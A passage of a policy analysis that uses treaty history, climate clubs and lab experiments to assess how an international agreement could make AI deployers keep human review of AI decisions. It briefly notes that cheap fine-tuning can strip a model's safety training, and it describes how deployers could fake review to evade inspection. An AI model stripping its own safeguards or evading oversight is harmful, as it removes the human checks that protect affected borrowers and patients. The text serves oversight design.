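The treaty also made joining cheaper for poorer countries. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up under a 1990 decision paid the added cost. Rich countries set aside $160 million for the fund's first three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and since 2009 every member of the United Nations has belonged to it.

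South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the best evidence that the penalty mattered. Its factories made 36 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's trade provisions threatened its access to American and European markets.

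India and China are better evidence that the fund led countries to join, because both made clear that they would join only if they got enough money. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the 1990 decision, although the treaty already provided for a trade ban on outsiders.

The OECD paper concludes that nobody can separate the penalty's effect from the fund's. In its account, the fund brought in India and China, and the penalty then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. Temporary payments to the first deployers that join would work the same way. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites further support from the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that the trade restriction led some countries to join because others already had.

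Barrett argues that each rich country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had followed, so the penalty doesn't explain why they acted. It mainly served to stop production from moving abroad, which also made the threat believable, and to bring in other countries. According to Barrett, members never had to impose it.

Barrett also calls the starting conditions unusually favorable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes cost little compared with the damage, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. Few AI deployers would profit from human review in that way, although a company that supplies trained reviewers might.

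### Kyoto and the G7's Climate Club

The Kyoto Protocol has no penalty on outsiders, as Barrett pointed out in 1998, yet it has 192 parties, including the European Union. But most of them never had to limit their emissions, and many of the limits were easy to meet. Australia was allowed to emit 8 percent more than in 1990. Ukraine only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by more than half as its economy shrank.

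The treaty lost members, or failed to gain them, where its limits required real cuts. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) reports that by 2006 Canada's emissions were 28 percent above its limit and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 and left a year later. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but accepted no limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

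Members also had to weaken the agreement to keep others in. After the United States pulled out, they gave Canada, Japan and Russia generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests. According to Barrett, a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behavior, and Kyoto's negotiators repeatedly gave up some of one to get more of another.

This history broadly fits the theory, but Kyoto did better than the models predict. In the simplest models, a stable agreement can have only two or three members, and in Nordhaus's simulation every member left. Under Kyoto, all the countries that stayed bound by their limits through the first period, which ended in 2012, met them, although some had to buy permits from other countries.

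One reason may be that much of the group wasn't relying on self-enforcement. The European Union's members can bind one another through EU law, and fifteen of them shared a joint limit. By 2007 only six of the fifteen were within their individual limits, but the others could still comply if their combined total stayed within the joint limit.

Free-riding may not have been the main reason for the American refusal. Ratification needed 67 Senate votes, and Barrett says the treaty had little if any political support in the United States.

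The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, launched a Climate Club in December 2022. Unlike the club Nordhaus proposed, whose name it took, it doesn't require members to charge a common carbon price or put tariffs on outsiders. Its members discuss standards and policies for cleaner heavy industry and help developing countries find finance. By 2025 the club had more than 40 members, but because it requires so little of them, its growth doesn't show whether a demanding club would hold together.

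According to Barrett and Dannenberg, an early draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement contained several options for trade measures, but no climate agreement negotiated by 2019 was linked to trade. No group of countries has yet tried Nordhaus's uniform tariff, so the evidence for it comes from models and from treaties on other subjects.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union now charges for the carbon in some imports. The charge covers steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity imported since January 2026, but importers will not start buying the certificates to pay it until February 2027. The charge is small at first because European producers still get most of their emission permits free. It will rise as the EU phases out those free permits by 2034.

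The charge depends on the carbon emitted in making a product, not on whether the country of origin has joined any climate agreement. Suppose the charge is fully in force, the EU's carbon price is €80 a ton and the producer has already paid €30 a ton at home. The importer then owes €50 for each ton emitted. Importers would owe almost nothing on goods from a clean factory in a country without a climate policy, and could still owe something on goods from a dirty factory in a country with a strict one.

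The charge, like the carbon duties that Nordhaus considered too weak, is meant to stop production from moving to places without carbon prices, not to make countries join an agreement. Barrett points out that border charges are also harder to design than a penalty for staying out, because they require estimating the emissions behind each product.

The EU's charge still gives other governments a reason to tax carbon. In the example, the exporter's government could raise its own carbon price to €80 and collect the €50 itself, at no extra cost to companies that sell to Europe. But it could limit the increase to a few export industries.

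The best evidence so far that the charge has changed other countries' policies is timing. Turkey, a large supplier of steel to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminum in the same year. However, China had announced in 2017, four years before the EU published its proposal, that it planned to include those industries. The charge may have sped up decisions like these, but nobody has shown that they wouldn't have happened without it.

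### A penalty used to block an agreement

Penalties enforced at ports have worked for shipping. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, which spread a new technical standard for oil tankers. Coastal countries had their own reasons to ban tankers that didn't meet the standard from their ports, so shipowners had to believe the ban would be enforced.

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to add a carbon price to the same treaty. Ships cause about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A ship that missed its targets would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping.

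Before the members met again in October to adopt it formally, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. This time the members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

In September 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the plan had come through more negotiations largely intact. But the postponed vote, for which the IMO had reserved December 4, never took place. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that the regular committee would use the day instead. By then, some delegations were arguing that the treaty couldn't include mandatory payments.

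The committee approved an outline for a weaker plan. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline for now replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single, unspecified one. Shipowners that missed the target could invest in cleaner shipping, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the head of the IMO, Arsenio Dominguez, said talks in April 2027 would concentrate on this new text and not reopen the old plan. According to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), any carbon price would start in 2029 at the earliest, and 2030 would be the first year in which ships had to comply.

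Most countries still supported the main features of the original plan in December, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The shift in votes between April and October 2025 suggests that the American threats worked, but other factors may have contributed. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had opposed the plan from the start, and a country could vote for a delay without rejecting a carbon price. Dominguez also blamed changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts. He defended the decision not to force a vote in 2026 by saying that countries would need to cooperate later on the detailed rules.

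In the models of climate clubs, outsiders retaliate after members have penalized them. Here the retaliation came before the agreement existed and was aimed at countries that might vote for it. Any government with a large enough market can use the same tool, whether it supports an agreement or opposes it. Anyone assessing an oversight agreement should therefore ask who would want it to fail and what they could withhold from its founders. The ten deployers might depend on a supplier of AI models that earns more when nobody reviews the decisions. If that supplier could threaten them one at a time, the first to sign would need a promise of help from the others.

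### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people would use a trade penalty to make one another contribute to a public good. They put German students into groups of five for 25 rounds, with 20 groups in each treatment. Each round, every student handed in a red or a black card. A red card paid two tokens to everyone in the group, including the student who handed it in. A black card paid five tokens to its owner alone. A student always earned three more tokens by choosing black, but all five earned more if everyone chose red than if everyone chose black.

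Everyone also earned tokens from "trade" with the other four, although the instructions never used that word. For the first five rounds these tokens were guaranteed. After that, the groups voted every five rounds on whether to link the two games. In the linked game, students traded only with those who had handed in the same color. Each trading partner was worth one token in the low-gain treatments and three in the high-gain treatments.

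Linking turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. With low gains from trade, a player earned more by choosing red only if all four others also chose it (14 tokens instead of 13). With high gains, it was enough for three others to choose red.

The treatments also differed in how a group decided to link. In some, a single vote was enough, and nobody had to hand in red cards afterwards. In others, linking needed three of five votes when gains were high and four when they were low, and those who had voted for it had to hand in red cards for the next five rounds. The second rule resembles a treaty with a minimum participation threshold.

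| Rule and gains from trade | Groups that linked at the first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups that linked at the last vote | Red cards in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, high gains | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Binding majority, high gains | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| One vote, low gains | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Binding majority, low gains | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

When one vote was enough, groups linked sooner but often failed to coordinate. With low gains, they failed about half the time. After the first vote, the linked groups in that treatment earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round, less than the 11.3 they had earned before linking. In 15 of 18 cases of failure, groups kept failing or gave up on linking. Under the binding rule, groups took longer to link but almost always cooperated once they had.

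The students handed in more red cards than the theory predicts, but were less willing to link. The theory predicts no red cards in the unlinked game, but students handed in 40 to 46 percent of them in the first five rounds. Groups that played the unlinked game in the last five rounds, including some that had tried linking and given up, handed in only 17 to 36 percent. Under the binding rule, the theory predicts that everyone will vote to link, since a vote costs nothing if too few others agree. Yet half or more of the groups fell short at the first vote. Under this rule, students who never played the linked game expected the others to behave much the same in either game, so they may not have seen what linking would change.

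A majority vote alone didn't help. In two further treatments, linking required a majority vote but nobody had to hand in red cards afterwards, and these groups did no better than groups in which one vote was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, the published version of the study, conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. Deployers should therefore sign a binding text that takes effect once signatures reach a threshold, rather than let one member start a boycott. If the first round of signatures falls short, they should hold another.

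The risk of failure is greater still if outsiders retaliate, as they did automatically in the experiment. In the accompanying model, a country then gains by joining only if more than half of the others have joined. If it thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join, staying out is the safer choice. For the ten deployers, with penalties of $500,000 in both directions, an outsider would gain by joining only once eight had joined, compared with six without retaliation.

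The experiment left an important part of the theory untested. The rules of the linked game imposed the penalties, so no student had to decide whether to punish someone at a loss to themselves. The results show that people can coordinate when they know a penalty will follow, but not that deployers would impose one.

### Experiments on the size of coalitions

Other experiments have tested how many people join when outsiders face no penalty. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few people joined when members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. This confirmed the pessimistic prediction for demanding agreements.

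Theory also predicts that easier terms will attract more members, but in the experiment they didn't. Membership and contributions both rose when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, so how the terms were set mattered as well as how strict they were. If the founders simply announce the proposed standard of three minutes of review per case for the ten deployers, the others might therefore not join, even though the standard is modest.

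The small-coalition paradox has had little support in the laboratory. One experiment found very limited support for two predictions of Barrett's repeated game: that more people cooperate when contributing costs more, and that the number of cooperators doesn't depend on the size of the group. The stable size of five is therefore a poor forecast of how many deployers would sign, even if the incentives behind it are real.

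People also care about what others get. In the models, a deployer joins if it gains by joining, even if outsiders gain much more. But in another experiment, profitable coalitions formed less often when the gap between members' and outsiders' payoffs was wider, even though the number of members needed was the same. In the running example, five members would earn $1 million each and the outsiders $5 million each, so some founders might refuse out of resentment. Large payments to late joiners would make this resentment worse.

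If members have to pay an inspector, a coalition needs more members before any of them gains, so theory predicts larger stable coalitions and more of the public good. But in an experiment where members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement, groups provided less of the public good, partly because the larger coalitions were harder to form and partly because many members cheated. Groups provided significantly more when the coalition could form only if everyone joined. Requiring every signature might work better for a few similar deployers than the theory suggests, although a single deployer with unusually high costs could still block the agreement.

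## Choosing a penalty that works in AI

The $500,000 a year that each member could cost an outsider has so far been just a number. To impose it, members would have to withhold something that outsiders want, such as customers, advanced chips or the use of leading AI models. Five questions help to compare these penalties:

1. Can members actually deny the thing to outsiders?
2. How much would an outsider lose without it?
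3. How much would members lose by withholding it?
4. Can anyone see whether a deployer has stopped its oversight?
5. Does the penalty grow when the saving from dropping oversight grows?

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for using market access. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write the organization's standards into its law and show that its regulators can enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips and models to those countries.

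Aviation already works much this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the government does not. This gives airlines that want to fly there a reason to want proper supervision at home.

Certification can also put pressure on deployers that sell nothing abroad, such as a hospital that treats only local patients. If the hospital's country exports AI services, it could lose those exports unless its government made every deployer, including the hospital, keep human review.

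Trager and colleagues suggest that a country must put the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. This would reduce the temptation to leave punishment to others. In the running example, a member that keeps buying from the outsider saves $200,000 a year, but it would lose $4 million if the other eight then treated it as an outsider too. Punishment would also be the default, because a government would have to change its law to avoid it. They acknowledge that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

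A ban on all goods made with uncertified AI would be hard to apply. An outsider's AI might have designed a chair or scheduled its delivery, and the chair would show no sign of it. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals because they couldn't detect traces of the chemicals. Members of an oversight agreement would do better to start with AI services themselves.

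They would also have to write their own standards, because those that Trager and colleagues sketch mainly concern licenses for training large models and running large data centers, not the review of individual decisions. The plan also covers only civilian AI. The EU AI Act likewise excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national-security use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in other countries and notes that the rules for those uses are often unpublished. A state that removed people from its military decisions would therefore not risk losing civilian trade.

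### Making oversight a condition of sale

The EU AI Act comes close to making human oversight a condition of selling AI in Europe. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to foreign deployers if people use the results there. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as judging creditworthiness, the seller must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. A company that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

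The ten deployers' promise goes further than the Act, which generally requires that someone be able to intervene, but not that a person review each decision before it takes effect. The main exception is identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties have not yet put any pressure on outsiders. A 2026 amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

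Even then, a foreign company could meet the Act's terms for its European customers but not for others. Trager and colleagues point out that Apple, Google and other companies adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market. Human review may not spread as easily, because a company can extend a privacy policy to the rest of the world at little extra cost but has to pay a reviewer for every additional decision.

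Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose that democracies form a coalition and take "digital border measures" against AI services that lack a safety certificate. They expect this to make companies compete on verified performance. The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't specify who would join, how large the coalition's market would have to be, or how to block a service delivered over the internet.

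Members would probably have to control the buyers. Banks and hospitals need licenses, so regulators can forbid them to rely on uncertified decisions. Individuals and office workers are harder to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

### Chips and computing power

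Advanced chips are easier to withhold than software because they are physical and few companies make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

The United States has used this advantage, though never to promote human oversight. In January 2025, its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could get almost none. In May, a new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which was formally repealed in late 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). A threat that may disappear after four months is unlikely to persuade a deployer to hire reviewers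 for years.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to close a loophole that let companies get around the limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries.

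Neither rule offers a country more chips for keeping people in charge of AI decisions. A penalty encourages a country to join an agreement only if joining ends the penalty. China would still face the American controls even if every Chinese bank had people review its AI's loan refusals.

Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, looks more like a club. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, its members agree to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Partners earn that trust through secure supply chains and fair market practices. The declaration describes trustworthy AI systems as essential but includes no call to keep them under human control.

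Pax Silica has grown quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) says it began with a handful of countries. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a June 2026 summit, where 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity. Critics whom Bean quotes call the group non-binding and unfocused.

In November, only ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology: the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The number may have dropped from 35 to ten because countries hesitate as the subject becomes more sensitive, or because some did not attend the meeting. Even this declaration creates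 no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties, though it does set up five working groups (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

Members of Pax Silica could add human oversight to the terms of access, but China might not see that as a genuine invitation. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain.

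Outsiders can also get chips despite the controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, probably far more than a bank needs to assess loans. One case doesn't show how common smuggling is, and enforcement is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a later investigation into diverted chips.

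Besides smuggling, outsiders can get around the controls by using larger numbers of weaker chips or by buying Chinese ones such as Huawei's. Despite working under the American export limits, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that competed with the leading ones.

Losing access to new chips wouldn't hurt most deployers enough to work as a penalty. A company that trains leading models needs huge numbers of chips, but a lender can run a finished model on a few, and the chips it already owns keep working. Running a model also keeps getting cheaper. Gomes cites evidence that the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Catalini and colleagues expect export controls to lose their force as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

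### Access to leading models

Members could instead reward deployers that keep human review by offering them the best AI models at a low price. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and help poorer countries monitor their companies, so that those countries can join cheaply. Countries that stayed out would miss out on these benefits.

Some developers already make access to their models conditional on human oversight. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for instance, forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit and medicine without human review. But a developer sees only the requests that reach its model, and can't tell whether a person reads the answers.

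The offer is worth only as much as the model's advantage over the best alternative. For many deployers, the alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In late 2026 the best of these come from China and trail the leading closed models by some months. Suppose the leading model earns a deployer $10 million a year and a free one earns it $8 million. Losing access costs the deployer $2 million, which is less than the $3 million it saves by dropping the review. If the free model earned it only $6 million, losing access would cost $4 million, and the deployer would do better to keep the review.

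Developers can't solve this problem by building the review into open-weight models. If they trained a model to refuse a final loan decision until a person had approved it, users could retrain it to stop refusing. In research that Gomes cites, ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

Gomes argues that restrictions push users to operate where nobody can check them, unless they have a supervised alternative. A bank that loses its account with a monitored cloud service might run a downloaded model in its own building, where no outside company keeps records. Subsidizing access to monitored services would let auditors check more deployers. This argument favors rewards for small deployers over bans, although Gomes's evidence concerns smuggled chips and unauthorized software rather than human review.

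Withholding models also costs developers sales. The American government would have mixed feelings about this, because American companies make most of the leading models and BIS says the country is committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use.

The next table compares the three penalties.

| Question | Market access | Advanced chips | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
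| Can members deny it? | Mostly, if the buyers need licenses | Partly, because of smuggling and rented computing power | Yes for closed models, but free ones can replace them |
| What does an outsider lose? | Its profit from sales to members | A lot if it trains large models, little if it only uses them | The closed model's advantage over a free one |
| What do members lose? | Cheaper services | Sales of chips | Sales of model access |
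| Does it help to reveal a breach? | Yes, because buyers can demand records and run tests | Only with special hardware | Only partly, through usage records |
| Does it grow with the saving from dropping oversight? | Only if the outsider's exports grow too | Not reliably, since running a model gets cheaper | Only if the advantage over free models grows |

Market access is the most promising for deployers, mainly because it gives buyers some power to inspect.

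### Telling real review from a click

Members can't punish a breach they can't detect, and it is hard to tell from a decision whether a human reviewed it. A reviewer who approves everything may even comply with the agreement's wording.

Testing the AI model doesn't solve this, because even a perfect evaluation would show how good the model is but not whether anyone checks its work. Evaluations also can't currently certify a system as safe, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues.

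Sellers of sustainable timber have a similar problem, because wood from a well-managed forest looks like any other wood. As Trager and colleagues explain, the Forest Stewardship Council deals with this by certifying every company that handles the wood. The equivalent for AI decisions is a record of each step, which should include the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's identity, when the reviewer opened and decided the case, and the outcome. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months.

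Catalini and colleagues propose cryptographic receipts that would let countries demand proof of how a service reached its results. A receipt can show which version of a model ran. If each entry in a log contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, inspectors can detect later changes. They should still compare the number of entries with the number of loans a bank granted and refused, in case the bank left decisions out.

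Hardware can add another check. Gomes discusses chips that can confirm which software they have run. Members could require a system on such chips to hold back each decision until a reviewer releases it with a personal key. But older chips lack this feature, and a reviewer can use the key without reading the case.

Records expose the most careless deployers, such as one whose reviewer approves 2,400 cases in an eight-hour day, spending 12 seconds on each. But a deployer could hide careless review by making its reviewers wait a minute before they click. If reviewers rarely overrule the AI, it may be because the AI is good. Reviewers may also be asking a second AI system for the answer, which Catalini and colleagues warn creates false confidence because similar systems share blind spots.

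Planting errors is a better test. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An inspector could insert cases with a wrong AI recommendation and count how many the reviewer corrects. Suppose the inspector plants ten errors, a reviewer must catch at least five to pass, and a reviewer who actually reads a case notices the error 80 percent of the time.

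| Reviewer | Errors caught on average | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every case | 80% | 99% |
| Reads half the cases | 40% | 37% |
| Reads one case in eight | 10% | 0.2% |

Planting ten errors is enough to identify a reviewer who hardly reads anything, but one who reads half the cases has a fair chance of passing. If there are 20 planted errors and reviewers have to catch at least 12, the reviewer who reads half the cases passes 6 percent of the time and an attentive reviewer passes 99 percent of the time. Reviewers mustn't know which cases are tests, and the inspector has to withdraw the test cases before they affect a real borrower or patient.

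The inspector should not work for the deployer. Hans Blix, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to an elevator company's, and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. Anyone who certifies a country also has to look beyond its laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which monitors efforts against money laundering, assesses both what a country's laws require and whether the country achieves 11 defined outcomes.

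The less often inspectors catch a breach, the larger the penalty has to be. In the running example, a deployer whose reviewers only pretend to work saves up to $3 million a year. If nine members can impose a penalty of $4.5 million, the chance of detection within the year must be at least two in three to deter the breach. If the chance is only one in four, the penalty must be at least $12 million.

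### An example: brain scans for foreign hospitals

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company in a country outside the agreement uses AI to read brain scans. It reads 400,000 scans a year for hospitals in member countries and 600,000 for hospitals at home. It earns $10 per scan before the cost of any review, and a radiologist's check costs $6 per scan.

Members can deny the company most of their market by having their regulators forbid hospitals to rely on reports that no radiologist has checked. Regulators could enforce this because there are far fewer hospitals than patients, and hospitals all need licenses and keep records. A patient could still send a scan to a foreign website, but most of the company's business with members would be within the regulators' reach.

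**What would the company lose?** That depends on how much review the members demand.

| The company's choice | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| Review nothing and lose the members' hospitals | $6 million |
| Review only the scans from members | $7.6 million |
| Review every scan | $4 million |

If members require review only of the scans they buy, the company will comply, but patients in its own country will get no benefit. If members insist that it review every scan, it will stop selling to them, because it would earn $6 million without them and only $4 million by complying.

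Certifying the whole country could change this. Suppose the country's AI companies together earn $80 million a year from members, and reviewing all its consequential AI decisions would cost the country $50 million more than it thinks the reviews are worth. Its government would do better to join and require review by law, even though the scan company would be worse off. A country that earned only $30 million from members would stay out.

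If the company left and the next supplier charged $2 more per scan, members' hospitals would pay an extra $800,000 a year. A shortage of radiologists could be more serious, because a patient with a brain bleed can die if the report is late. The agreement would need an exception that allows emergency treatment to start before the check.

Members could check for a breach by having their hospitals send the company test scans that look like ordinary ones. Inspectors would first need to find scans that the AI misreads and most radiologists read correctly. The company's answers would then show whether a radiologist had looked. These tests wouldn't cover the 600,000 scans from the company's home country, so certifiers would have to run similar tests there.

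**Would the penalty still work as AI use grows?** If the number of scans doubled everywhere, the company's profit from members and the cost of reviewing their scans would both double, so it would still comply for those scans. The country is less certain to keep complying. If AI took over more decisions at home while exports stayed the same, the net cost of review could rise from $50 million to $90 million, and the country would do better to give up its $80 million of exports than to comply.

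Reviewing each scan could also become more expensive. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking work rises with the checker's pay and with the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and falls with the checker's experience. They expect experienced people to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior jobs where people gain experience. Members could respond by extending the penalty to more imports or by paying to train radiologists.

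## Testing the AI agreements now proposed

Companies, governments and researchers have proposed several agreements to restrain AI. The same six questions apply to each: who must join, what members give up, what outsiders gain, what penalty outsiders face, who imposes it, and when it starts. Most of these agreements aim to slow or control the building of stronger AI, but the ten deployers' promise concerns human oversight of AI already in use.

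### Why stopping development differs from overseeing use

A single outsider can defeat an agreement to stop building stronger AI. If nine of ten countries stop training new models and the tenth builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the other nine have only delayed it. An outsider does much less damage to an oversight agreement. If nine of ten deployers review their decisions, they produce nine tenths of the possible gain, whatever the tenth does.

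In other ways, stopping development is easier than enforcing human review. Only a few companies and countries can build leading models, and they need large stocks of chips that inspectors can count. Fear of superintelligence can also deter a country from development, as in the race models, whereas deployers have no comparable fear of skipping a review.

The small stable sizes calculated for the ten deployers therefore apply mainly to oversight agreements. Two countries could be enough for an agreement to stop development if they control the chips. The agreement would then depend less on the coalition's size than on whether each country can catch the other cheating in time and whether they would act against a third country.

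### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with a limit on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that limit. But the companies set their own limits, and the text contained no penalty for breaking the promise or for staying out. The theory predicts that such an agreement will attract members easily, because each one decides how demanding its own obligations will be.

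Several of the frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if rivals do less. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

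Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which said the company "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry.

Clauses like these could work as a threat, similar to the strategy Grim, under which all ten deployers stop reviewing if one stops. But Barrett's objection to Grim applies to these clauses too, because the remaining deployers would still gain by reviewing. The companies' clauses are even weaker threats, since they permit a company to respond but don't require it to. They protect the company from falling behind, but they deter a rival only if that rival cares about other companies' safeguards.

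The clauses can also let the least careful company end review at all the others, even if it never signed anything. Suppose nine of ten deployers have clauses of different strictness, and the tenth has promised nothing. One of the nine keeps reviewing only if all nine others do, another only if at least eight others do, and so on down to one that needs a single partner. If the tenth deployer stops reviewing, the strictest of the nine stops too, which releases the next strictest, until nobody reviews.

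Anthropic has said it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Like a minimum participation threshold, this conditional promise protects whoever goes first but gives rivals no new reason to follow.

A law can make companies obey their frameworks without making the frameworks strict. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break their own frameworks. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats this flexibility as an advantage of voluntary rules in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that requirements written in advance can consume most of a company's compliance effort and still miss the biggest risks. The flexibility is also a weakness, because rivals can't be sure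 that a company's commitments will last.

### Declarations among states

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will seek agreement on it in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
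- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The ability to step in is closest to what the ten deployers would promise. But the announcement doesn't list the decisions covered, require that they be reviewed, or set a penalty for a country that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

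Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise. This could encourage countries to join if Britain reserved the expertise for members, but the offer has no such condition.

Penalties are hard to agree on in the G20 because it works by consensus. One country can block a text, just as one deployer could block an agreement that needed all ten signatures. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reported that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Days later, all G20 members backed American-led principles that favor existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November President Trump rejected global AI regulation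 while President Xi of China called for cooperation on safety.

The September principles leave some room for an oversight agreement, because existing bank and hospital regulators could require human review. A penalty on countries that don't require it would be much harder to get through the G20.

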